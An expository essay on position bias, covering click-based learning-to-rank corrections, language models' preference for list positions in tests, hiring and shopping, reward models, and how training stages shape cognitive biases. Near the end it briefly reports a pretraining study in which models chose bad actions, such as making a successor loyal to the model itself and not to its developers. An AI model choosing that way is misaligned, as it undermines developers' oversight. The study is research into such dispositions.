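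It is hard to find out how often people look at each result, because click rates alone don't show it. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), simulated clicks designed to resemble those on the Chinese search engine Baidu fell from 42% for the first result to 16% for the second and 4% for the tenth. Part of that drop reflects relevance, since a search engine tries to put the best results first.

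Randomly swapping results separates the effect of position from the effect of the item itself. Suppose the engine swaps A and B in a small random share of searches, and 40% of users click A when it is first but 20% when it is second. The item is the same, so the ratio of 0.5 must come from the position. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They estimated that users were about 12% as likely to examine the least-viewed positions as the first.

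Swaps give some users a slightly worse list. Companies can avoid this by using variation that already exists. A large search engine often tests several rankings at once, so the same page appears in different places for the same query. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, used such differences in Baidu's records to estimate the bias. A second method, which compares similar pages rather than identical ones, gave broadly the same answer. However, they suspect that the pages' positions didn't vary by chance. If the engine put a page higher for users who were more likely to want it, some of the extra clicks were due to relevance rather than position.

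The 2016 study also tested the correction on real users. Joachims and colleagues trained two ranking programs on the same 21 days of clicks, one with inverse weighting and one without. They mixed the two programs' results into a single list and counted which program's results people clicked more. The corrected program won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). It also did better than the search engine's existing hand-tuned ranking, winning on 87 queries and losing on 48.

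In simulations where the relevant pages were known, the uncorrected program hardly improved with more clicks. The corrected one came close to a program trained on expert labels, even though a third of the clicks were on irrelevant pages. The simulations also varied how strongly position affected users, and the correction helped whenever the effect was substantial.

Clicks are an unusually clear case of a human bias passing into an AI system. Eye-tracking and randomly swapping results measure the bias, and the search engine's records contain the biased clicks used as training labels. The two programs in the live test learned from the same clicks by the same method, so the difference between their rankings came from adjusting for position. The faces experiment showed the same thing in a laboratory, but here the labels came from people using a working search engine.

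The bias does change form on the way. People favour whatever is at the top of the list in front of them. The trained program scores each page without knowing where it will stand, so it can't favour the top of a list directly. It favours pages that earlier rankings put near the top, and other pages with similar features. (A language model that reads a list in its prompt can favour a place directly, which is a separate problem.)

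### Where the correction fails

Inverse weighting assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result, but people also click the top result because they trust it. If 40% of the users who have no use for A click it anyway because it is first, A gets 400 + 0.4 × 600 = 640 clicks. Even with exact figures for how often people look at each place, the corrected counts are 640 for A and 600 for B, so the wrong item stays on top.

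Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke address this problem in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020). Their solution is an affine correction, which subtracts the clicks due to trust before dividing. In the example, the share of users who click A in first place is

$$0.4 + 0.6\,\zeta_A = 0.64$$

which gives *ζ<sub>A</sub>* = 0.4, the true value. But the system now has to estimate two numbers for each position instead of one. Random swaps no longer give a single ratio either. Moving A from first to second place would cut its clicks from 640 to 200, a ratio of 0.31, while for B the ratio would be 300 to 760, or 0.39. Trust adds proportionally more clicks to an item that fewer people want.

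Weighted estimates are unsteady for items that people rarely see. If only 1% of users look at an item that 60% would want, it gets about 6 clicks in 1,000 searches, and each click counts as 100. The estimate is right on average, but two or three clicks more or fewer would change it by 200 or 300. To make it steadier, engineers often limit the weights, for example by treating any chance of being seen below 10% as 10%. The item's 6 clicks then count as 60 instead of 600, so much of the bias returns. An item that the engine never shows has no clicks to weight, just as an employer has no results for applicants it never interviewed.

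The correction can also fail because the old ranking was good. If result A always appears first and B always second, a 30% click rate for B could mean that half the users look at B and 60% of them want it, that three quarters look and 40% of them want it, or that everyone looks and 30% want it. Collecting more clicks in that fixed order would not show which explanation is right.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied this problem in two-tower models, which companies such as Airbnb and Yandex use for search. One part of the model estimates relevance from a page's content, and the other estimates the effect of its position. The two parts are trained together, but only the relevance part ranks results for users. The paper proves that such a model can separate the two effects if the same or similar pages appear in different positions. A good ranking makes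 this less common because it keeps more relevant pages at the top and less relevant ones at the bottom.

Even when the old ranking varies enough, a model that describes users imperfectly can make errors. In one simulation, the old ranking used 136 features of each page, but the new model had only 100 of them. The missing features explained why some pages were popular, so the new model wrongly attributed part of that popularity to position. This error grew as the old ranking varied less. Weighting each example by how rarely the page appeared in that position reduced the error, but had no effect if the ranking never varied.

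Earlier studies had found that new models got steadily worse as the old ranking got better. Part of this effect seems to be an artefact of how researchers simulated a good ranking. They sorted pages by experts' labels, which no model could fully reproduce from the features it was given. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke instead used a ranking that a model had learned from the features, the effect was much smaller.

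### The tests on Baidu's logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks, which researchers usually generate from the same click model that the correction assumes. In 2022 Baidu released records of more than 1.2 billion real searches, along with experts' relevance grades for the results of about 7,000 queries. The dataset's creators tested four corrections and found that none clearly beat a program trained on raw clicks. But they used a ready-made estimate of position bias rather than measuring it on Baidu, and every program they tested ranked pages worse than a random order.

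Hager, Deffayet and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with better programs and their own estimates of the bias. They trained small ranking programs on 1.8 million searches, and larger networks that read the text of the query and the page. Some learned to judge each result separately, and others learned from whole lists. The scores below add up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight on higher places:

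| Program | What it learned from | Raw clicks | Inverse weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ranking program | Separate results | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small ranking program | Whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Text-reading network | Separate results | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Text-reading network | Whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

For comparison, a random order scores 6.69. The correction made little difference to the small programs and made the large networks considerably worse. Some of that may be luck, because there was only one network for each method. Learning from whole lists helped much more than correcting for position.

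The clicks did contain a position bias, and all four ways of estimating it showed that it was strong. Programs that accounted for the bias predicted clicks better, but their rankings were no closer to how the experts would rank the pages.

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that mainly counts matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every program trained on clicks. It even beat programs that had its score as one of their inputs, so learning from clicks had made them worse by the experts' standard. Users and experts may have wanted different things. The test also differed from the training data, because the programs learned from pages in Baidu's top ten, while the experts also graded pages from much further down. The Baidu results show that correcting for position bias doesn't reliably improve rankings by this measure, perhaps because it can't fix either problem. They don't show that the bias is harmless.

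Later studies have had modest success by changing the model of how users behave. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found that about two thirds of Baidu searches with any clicks had exactly one, although most of the results were relevant. Users stop clicking once they have what they need, so a page they saw but didn't click may still be relevant. Yu and colleagues added a second weight for how likely the whole list was to attract a click. On a scale from 0 to 1, their program scored 0.502, compared with 0.495 for raw clicks and 0.493 for ordinary inverse weighting.

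*RewardRank* (2025) describes a program that learns to predict whether a list as a whole will get a click. The program scored 8.42 on the measure in the table, slightly above the 8.23 that Hager, Deffayet and colleagues got from their best small program, which used raw clicks.

Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, trains a program on how far down the list each user looked, instead of using clicks as labels for individual pages. If someone went on to the fourth result, the first three probably didn't include anything outstanding. On Baidu's records, the program's rankings were closer to the experts' grades than those of comparable programs trained on clicks.

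### When clicking the top result makes sense

Ma's method is based on the argument that favouring the top result can be rational. Users know that a search engine tries to put the best results first, so they can use the order to judge quality, and looking at more results takes time. In Ma's model, a sensible user stops when the best result so far is good enough compared with what the rest of the page is likely to offer. She may stop at the first result because it is excellent, because it is so poor that the rest of the page seems hopeless, or because she never intended to look further.

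By this account, the students who clicked the top result after Joachims and colleagues had swapped the order were reasonably relying on a cue that is usually good. Even so, their choices showed position bias.

If people click a result partly because the search engine ranked it first, their clicks are not independent evidence that it belongs there. A program that treats the clicks as independent counts the old ranking twice, so it needs a correction even if every user behaves rationally.

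Ma's model also implies that improving a ranking makes it harder to improve further. The better the top result usually is, the more users stop there, and the fewer records the engine collects about lower results. The engine is then less likely to detect that the fifth result should have been first. Randomly swapping results would provide some of the missing evidence, but each swap gives users a list that is slightly worse by the engine's estimates, and this expected loss in quality grows as the ranking improves.

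## Which places in a list language models favour, and why

A language model reads the whole list and can favour a place in it directly, unlike a search engine trained on clicks. Recent large models show fairly little of this bias when one item is clearly right, but can show much more when the items are nearly equal.

### Questions with a right answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each model took the test four times, with the right answer always in place A, then always in B, C or D. Li and colleagues asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, with or without five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst accuracy in English:

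| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. The solved examples seem to have caused much of this, since the loss was 15.3 points without them. Li and colleagues note that the right answers in such examples may be unevenly spread over the letters, and a small model might copy that pattern. The letters always ran from A to D down the list, so the test can't separate a preference for the first place from a preference for the letter A.

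Reasoning step by step reduced the gap for most models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned at length before answering, it was almost equally accurate in all four places.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is clearly more biased than the others, but among the rest the gaps don't shrink steadily with size. Qwen3-235B had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. The gap also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose a model always picks A when it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 70% of the answers, it scores 100% when A is correct and 70% otherwise, a gap of 30 points. If it knows 95%, the gap is 5 points, even though it guesses the same way.

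In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measure the habit separately by asking a model thousands of meaningless questions, with random letters as the options, and counting how often it picks each place. When they put the right answers to real questions only in places that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

Some of the largest gaps in Li and colleagues' study were in languages other than English. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English for the same kind of prompt. Qwen3-32B's gap was only 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. These tests used 1,425 questions for each place, so chance could produce a gap of about 2 points, but not 20. Li and colleagues do not explain these figures.

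Order also matters when a model has to find a fact in a long prompt. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Most models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end. The gaps in English were small, at 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier research on GPT-3.5 found a drop of more than 20 points for documents in the middle.

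### Choices between near-equals

A choice between two good applicants has no correct answer to check against, so a slight preference for one place in the list can decide who is chosen. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to choose between two CVs for the same profession. Across 30,690 decisions in 70 professions, they chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. The same rate would result if the models automatically chose the first CV in 27% of cases and ignored the order in the rest. All the models favoured the first candidate except Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which favoured the second.

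The order of the candidates had a larger effect than their sex or the letters used to label them. The models chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time.

Models differ widely in which list position they favour when booking hotels. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each in two orders. A model that ignored order would choose the earlier listing half the time. Five small models chose it 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever orders the listings largely decides which hotels they book. The larger Gemma 3 models chose it 56% to 66% of the time. Most of the Qwen3 models strongly preferred the later listing, choosing the earlier one only about 20% of the time, but the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, chose the earlier one 98.5% of the time.

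The favoured place can change with the type of item. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that all the models it tested favoured whichever name came first, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 82% of the time. With invented cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39% of the time.

Similar preferences appear when sources contradict each other. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test. Without any other preference, it would have chosen the first document's word 54% to 71% of the time, depending on the phrasing. Wording that marked a document as an official guideline or a recent update had about four times as much influence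 as order. The study used only 13 pairs of words, all from project management.

The order in which offers arrive can also matter. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents buy services, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. The second and third offers often won only 0% to 7% of the time. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. The agents could accept an offer before the others arrived, so this is partly a failure to wait rather than a preference for a place in a list.

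### Breaking ties or changing the choice

List order harms the buyer when it makes a model choose a worse product, but not when it just makes the model take the first of two identical ones.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much being listed first is worth in money. They showed models two matched products and raised the price of the first until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, every model almost always chose the first product. For models that were highly sensitive to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so order mattered mainly when prices were nearly equal. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A buyer using Nova Micro or Llama 3.1 8B could pay far too much because of the order of a list.

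When the products also carried sales messages, GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time overall, and about 65% of the time when the messages had little effect.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) looked for preferences hidden by list order. They asked three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose between similar résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, each model chose the colour in the same place at least 98% of the time for each group of colours. Every colour therefore won about half its comparisons, as if the model had no preference among the colours.

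An example from Yin and colleagues shows why that can be misleading. Suppose a model values colour *a* at 5.0 and colour *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. With no randomness, the first colour always wins:

$$a \text{ first: } 5.2 > 5.1 \qquad\qquad b \text{ first: } 5.3 > 5.0$$

If a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first colour's value, colour *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and colour *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the comparisons, which reveals the preference for *b*.

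Yin and colleagues did the same with real models by raising the temperature to 1 and asking many times. This revealed a preference hidden at temperature 0 in eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour group. In one comparison of résumés, the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one as the other. The order of the options had therefore made the models choose less preferred options at temperature 0.

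The favoured place also depended on the quality of the options. Of two options, all three models tended to choose the first when both were good and the second when both were poor, although the level of quality at which the preference switched differed between models. With three poor options, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one.

### Human text and human ratings

The simplest explanation is that models learned the bias from people, who also often favour the first item, as the NBER's readers did. Training text could produce the bias in two ways. It might record many choices in which people took the first option for no good reason. Or writers might usually name the best option first, so that a model correctly learns to expect the first item to win, then wrongly expects the same of lists in random order. In the second case, the error would come from human text that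 contains no bias. Neither possibility has been tested directly, which would require training models on the same text with the lists reordered.

Human ratings are another possible route, through the reward models that developers use in post-training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of these. Each question listed four possible answers in a sentence, and the reward model scored a reply giving each one. Fein and colleagues compared how often the right reply scored highest when the question named it first and when it named it last. The table gives the difference in percentage points for three sets of questions:

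| Reward model | Favoured place | School mathematics | MMLU | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | Last | 37.2 | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | First | 18.2 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | First | 24.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | First | 7.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | First | 4.4 | 3.3 | 21.1 |

With lettered options, accuracy also varied with the position of the correct answer in all five models, most of all in DeBERTa. A language model trained with one of the four newer reward models could get more reward by choosing the first option when unsure, so post-training could plausibly create or strengthen a preference for the first item. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models to test this.

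The study also does not show that the reward models got the bias from people. Developers build a reward model from a language model, which may already be biased. The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their biases differ greatly. Skywork-Llama-8B has the largest gap of the three in mathematics and none on BigBench, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B has the opposite pattern. If the ratings were the only source of the bias, the three models should be more alike.

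Raters' own preference for the first item is also an unlikely source of this bias. A rater comparing two replies may favour the one on the left, but the reward model scores each reply separately, without information about its position. It would learn this bias only if raters preferred replies that choose the first option in the user's question.

### Attention that looks only backwards

The design of language models may favour early words, whatever text the models are trained on. A model processes text in many layers, and in each layer every word takes in information from other words, in proportions known as attention. In the usual design, a word can take in information only from itself and earlier words, because the model is trained to predict the next word and must not have access to it. Xinyi Wu, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias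 in Transformers* that this restriction favours early words and that the effect builds up over the layers.

A simplified model with four words shows how. Suppose every word divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier words. After one layer, the last word contains a quarter of each. In the second layer it again takes a quarter from each word, but the words have already mixed: the second is now half first word, and the third is one third first word. The first word's share of the last word is therefore

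$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52$$

Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

| Layers | First word | Second word | Third word | Fourth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The model predicts its answer from the last word, so early words have the most influence even though no layer gives them extra weight. Real models don't divide their attention equally. Each word also keeps some of its own content from layer to layer, and many designs give more weight to nearby words, which increases the influence of words at the end of the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe these effects as competing with the advantage of early words. If the effects favouring the start and the end are both strong, the middle has the least influence, which would fit the results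 with 20 documents.

Extra weight can help or hurt an item, depending on whether the model rates it as good or poor. Suppose the first of two colours gets 60% of the weight and the second 40%. If the model rates both at +2, the weighted scores are +1.2 and +0.8, and the first wins. If it rates both at −2, the scores are −1.2 and −0.8, and the second wins. This could explain why Yin and colleagues found that models favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. It might also explain why two models favour the middle of three poor options, if the middle has the least weight. This is speculative, and it doesn't fit Llama 3 8B, which showed no preference for the middle.

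The backward-looking design can't be the whole cause. All the Qwen3 models process text from left to right, yet Qwen3 0.6B nearly always booked the earlier hotel, while most of the larger models in its family favoured the later one.

### What training requires a model to recall

A third explanation is that the preference comes from the tasks models learn to perform. To predict the next word, a model sometimes needs a fact from far back in the text, such as a character's name, and sometimes only the last few words. Training rewards both abilities. If the last few words are useful more often, the model will become better at retrieving them and will favour the end of the prompt.

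Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this by training small models from scratch on memory tasks from psychology. Some tasks required recall from the whole list, and others required only the most recent items. Models trained on both kinds recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do. The recent-item tasks produced the advantage at the end. The advantage at the beginning arose even though the whole-list tasks gave every place equal importance, and the researchers attribute it partly to the models' left-to-right design. They also point to attention sinks, which are early words that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

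This experiment showed that changing the training changed the bias, and the explanation based on human text lacks this kind of evidence. The models developed a pattern that looks human without learning from people's biased choices. But the experiment tested recall, and a model choosing between two CVs can retrieve both and still favour one because of its place in the list. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that recall and choice are different problems, since items at both ends had an advantage when models searched documents, but mainly the first option did in multiple-choice questions.

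### Choosing with a limited memory

People and machines might also share a bias because both have limited resources. Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions* (2012) describes a result by the economist Yuval Salant, who modelled the chooser as an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of memory states. The automaton reads a list one item at a time, and after each one it either stops or moves to another state. To be sure of finding the best item, it has to store the best one so far, which takes about as many states as there are items. Salant proved that any automaton with too few states for this will have some bias.

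One way to choose with little effort is satisficing, which means setting a standard in advance and taking the first item that meets it. Suppose a traveller will accept any hotel rated 8 or higher and remembers only the hotel on the screen. If every hotel meets the standard, the traveller books the first, but if none does, the traveller reaches the end of the list and can book only the last. The rule therefore favours the first item in a good list and the last item in a poor one. A traveller who lowers the standard after rejecting each hotel could book one in the middle.

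Yin and colleagues think the shift with quality is unique to language models, and take it as a sign that models do more than copy human habits. But if Salant is right, a person who satisfices should show the same shift. The lack of reports about people may only mean that few researchers have compared good lists with poor ones.

It isn't clear that a language model choosing from a short list is limited in this way, since the first CV is still in the prompt when the model reads the second. The explanation fits the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* better, because they received offers one at a time and often stopped at the first. The paper calls this behaviour satisficing.

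### How much of the bias is human

There is little evidence that models learned this bias from people. Many models favour the first item, as people often do, but some favour the last, and the preference can reverse between models in the same family or when the items are cities instead of names. A bias learned from shared human text should be more uniform. No study has shown that changing the human choices or ratings in the training data changes which place a model favours. Rozado leaves open whether the bias comes from pretraining, post-training or something else.

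The evidence is stronger for causes that don't depend on human bias. The mathematics of attention shows how models can come to favour early items, and the memory experiments show that training demands can make them favour items at both ends of a list. People may have similar biases for similar reasons, since they too read in order and have limited memory, but that wouldn't mean the models got their biases from people. Human ratings could still strengthen a bias that began with the model's design, which is worth testing because newer reward models prefer the first item.

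### Asking in several orders

Telling a model to ignore the order of a list doesn't reliably stop it from favouring certain positions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that adding this instruction to shopping agents' prompts changed the effect of position by different amounts in different models but did not remove it.

A better method is to ask the same question with the list in different orders. With two items, a user asks once in each order and accepts the answer only if the model chooses the same item both times. With more items, the user can shuffle the list several times and take the most frequent answer. Jeong and colleagues tested this with ten shuffles on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave the right answer in all five repetitions for 389 of 500 questions, up from 337 with the original order.

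Trying every order quickly becomes impractical as a list grows. Two items have 2 possible orders, four have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million, so users of long lists can try only a sample. Judging 250 job applicants in pairs takes 31,125 comparisons, or 62,250 if the model compares each pair in both orders.

Swapping the order also can't reveal a preference if the model chooses by position alone. A model that always picks the first item will choose each item half the time, just as an indifferent model would. Buecheler and colleagues therefore warn against taking an even split to mean that two items are equally good. A user should record how often the answer changed with the order and treat those cases as undecided. Repeating the question at a higher temperature, as Yin and colleagues recommend, may reveal a weak preference, but it takes many more requests.

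A company that randomises the order avoids giving the same seller or applicant an advantage every time, but each decision still depends partly on luck, and the model may choose the worse option.

Other preferences can survive the swap. In Fitch's test, suppose the model likes the word "Waterfall" by an amount *w*, favours the document marked as recent by *f*, and favours the second document by *s* (negative if it favours the first). When the recent document recommends "Waterfall", the model's total preference for that word in the two orders is

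$$w + f + s \qquad \text{and} \qquad w + f - s$$

The average is *w* + *f*. Swapping has removed the effect of position (*s*), but the average still combines a preference for the word "Waterfall" (*w*) with a preference for the recent document (*f*). To separate them, Fitch ran two more versions in which the older document recommended "Waterfall", giving *w* − *f* − *s* and *w* − *f* + *s*. These average to *w* − *f*, so half the difference between the two averages is *f*.

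Developers can also try to remove the bias inside a model. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal numbers for answers in different places, averaged them for each place, and used the differences between those averages to find directions that represented position. They then removed the part of each new set of numbers that lay along those directions. On lettered mathematics questions, this reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four places from 27.7 points to 4.3. It barely changed the figure for Skywork-Llama-8B (7.6 before and 7.7 after), so developers would have to check the method on each model.

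## An experiment that traced biases to a stage of training

Comparing finished language models can't show which stage of training caused a bias, because developers vary the design, pretraining text and post-training all at once. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and post-training by swapping the instruction data used to finetune two models. They concluded that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results support a weaker claim, that a model's overall pattern of biases depends more on its base model than on its instruction data.

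### Two base models, two sets of instructions

The two base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had already made an instruction-tuned version of each. Instruction tuning is a first stage of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and answers. OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained both base models on both collections. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 models.

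They then scored the models on 32 biases. Each test compares a neutral prompt with a loaded one. In the test for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, the neutral prompt asks what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The loaded prompt first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. For 30 of the biases, the score is in essence

$$\text{score} = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

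where *a<sub>1</sub>* is the answer to the neutral prompt and *a<sub>2</sub>* the answer to the loaded one. The constant *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the model moves in the same direction as people. A model that answers 50% to the neutral prompt and 70% to the loaded one scores 0.29 for anchoring. A score of zero means that the loaded wording made no difference.

### Which models resembled each other

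Each model's 32 scores form a profile. To find out which profiles were most alike, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models first by base model and then by instruction data. They measured each grouping with the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance to its own group (*d<sub>own</sub>*) with its average distance to the other group (*d<sub>other</sub>*):

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}}, d_{\text{other}})}$$

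The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping makes no difference.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. But its score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. When Itzhak and colleagues used separate scores for each scenario, grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034), but both groupings beat chance. Neither grouping explains most of the differences between the models.

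Some of the remaining variation is due to chance. Three OLMo models trained on the same Tulu-2 data with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

The overall result also hides differences between biases. These are some of the averages over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
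|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Optimism bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) vary with the base model. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data instead. With 32 biases and three seeds, a few such patterns could arise by chance, but the general conclusion need not hold for every bias.

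The experiment couldn't trace optimism to a stage of training because none of the 12 models showed a clear optimism bias. Their scores ranged between −0.04 and 0.06, which Itzhak and colleagues count as indistinguishable from zero. The biases they studied don't include a preference for recent events or for the first item in a list.

Itzhak and colleagues also checked six models that other groups had built from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. They had trained their own 12 models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the base model's numbers fixed and training a smaller set of additions. That could have helped the base model's biases survive, but the six outside models had full training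 and showed the same pattern. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

### Whether pretraining planted the biases

Itzhak and colleagues found little bias in the base models on three measures, though one might expect a bias that comes from pretraining to appear there. One measure was of the certainty effect (preferring a sure outcome to a better gamble) and two were of belief bias. Five of the six base scores were between −0.03 and 0.04 and not significantly different from zero. The exception was T5's 0.09 for the certainty effect. After the original instruction tuning, all six scores differed from zero and ranged from −0.32 to 0.53.

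Most of these biases seem to have appeared during post-training. However, Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a latent bias that instruction tuning then reveals. They infer this from the similarity of models with the same base, but have not observed the bias in the base models.

The base models' low bias scores are only weak evidence that they absorbed no biases from their training text, though, because they could barely answer multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, OLMo's base model scored 28.6% and T5's 23.0%. A model that picks answers at random responds to neutral and loaded prompts in the same way on average, so its bias score is about zero even if it absorbed biases from its training text.

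Even if the biases originate in the base model, human text may not be their source. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. OLMo processes text only from left to right, whereas part of T5 processes the whole prompt in both directions. Llama-2 and Mistral are more alike, but they also differ in more than their training text.

A model can also develop human-like distortions without reading any prose. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a very small model on a million sums such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. When the sums used probabilities and amounts about as often as they occur in real life, the model's internal numbers represented losses about 1.4 times as steeply as gains, compared with a classic estimate of 2.25 for people. This distortion came from pretraining on correct arithmetic,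 which contained no biased human judgements to copy. The model made no choices itself, so the result is evidence about how it represented amounts rather than how it would gamble.

### Changing only the pretraining text

A direct test would be to pretrain two models of the same design, one on text with the bias and one on text without it, and then give both the same post-training. The closest experiments changed the pretraining text in this way but measured something other than cognitive bias.

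Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The base models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in the other:

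| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effects of pretraining text on a model's disposition can last through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about good AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

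Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined social stereotypes in 25 models that shared a design but differed in their pretraining text. The models showed broadly similar stereotypes. On one test, where 50% means no preference for the stereotype, models trained on two different large collections of text scored 61.0% and 61.9%, and a model trained on a mixture scored 63.5%. In a separate model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training changed it little.

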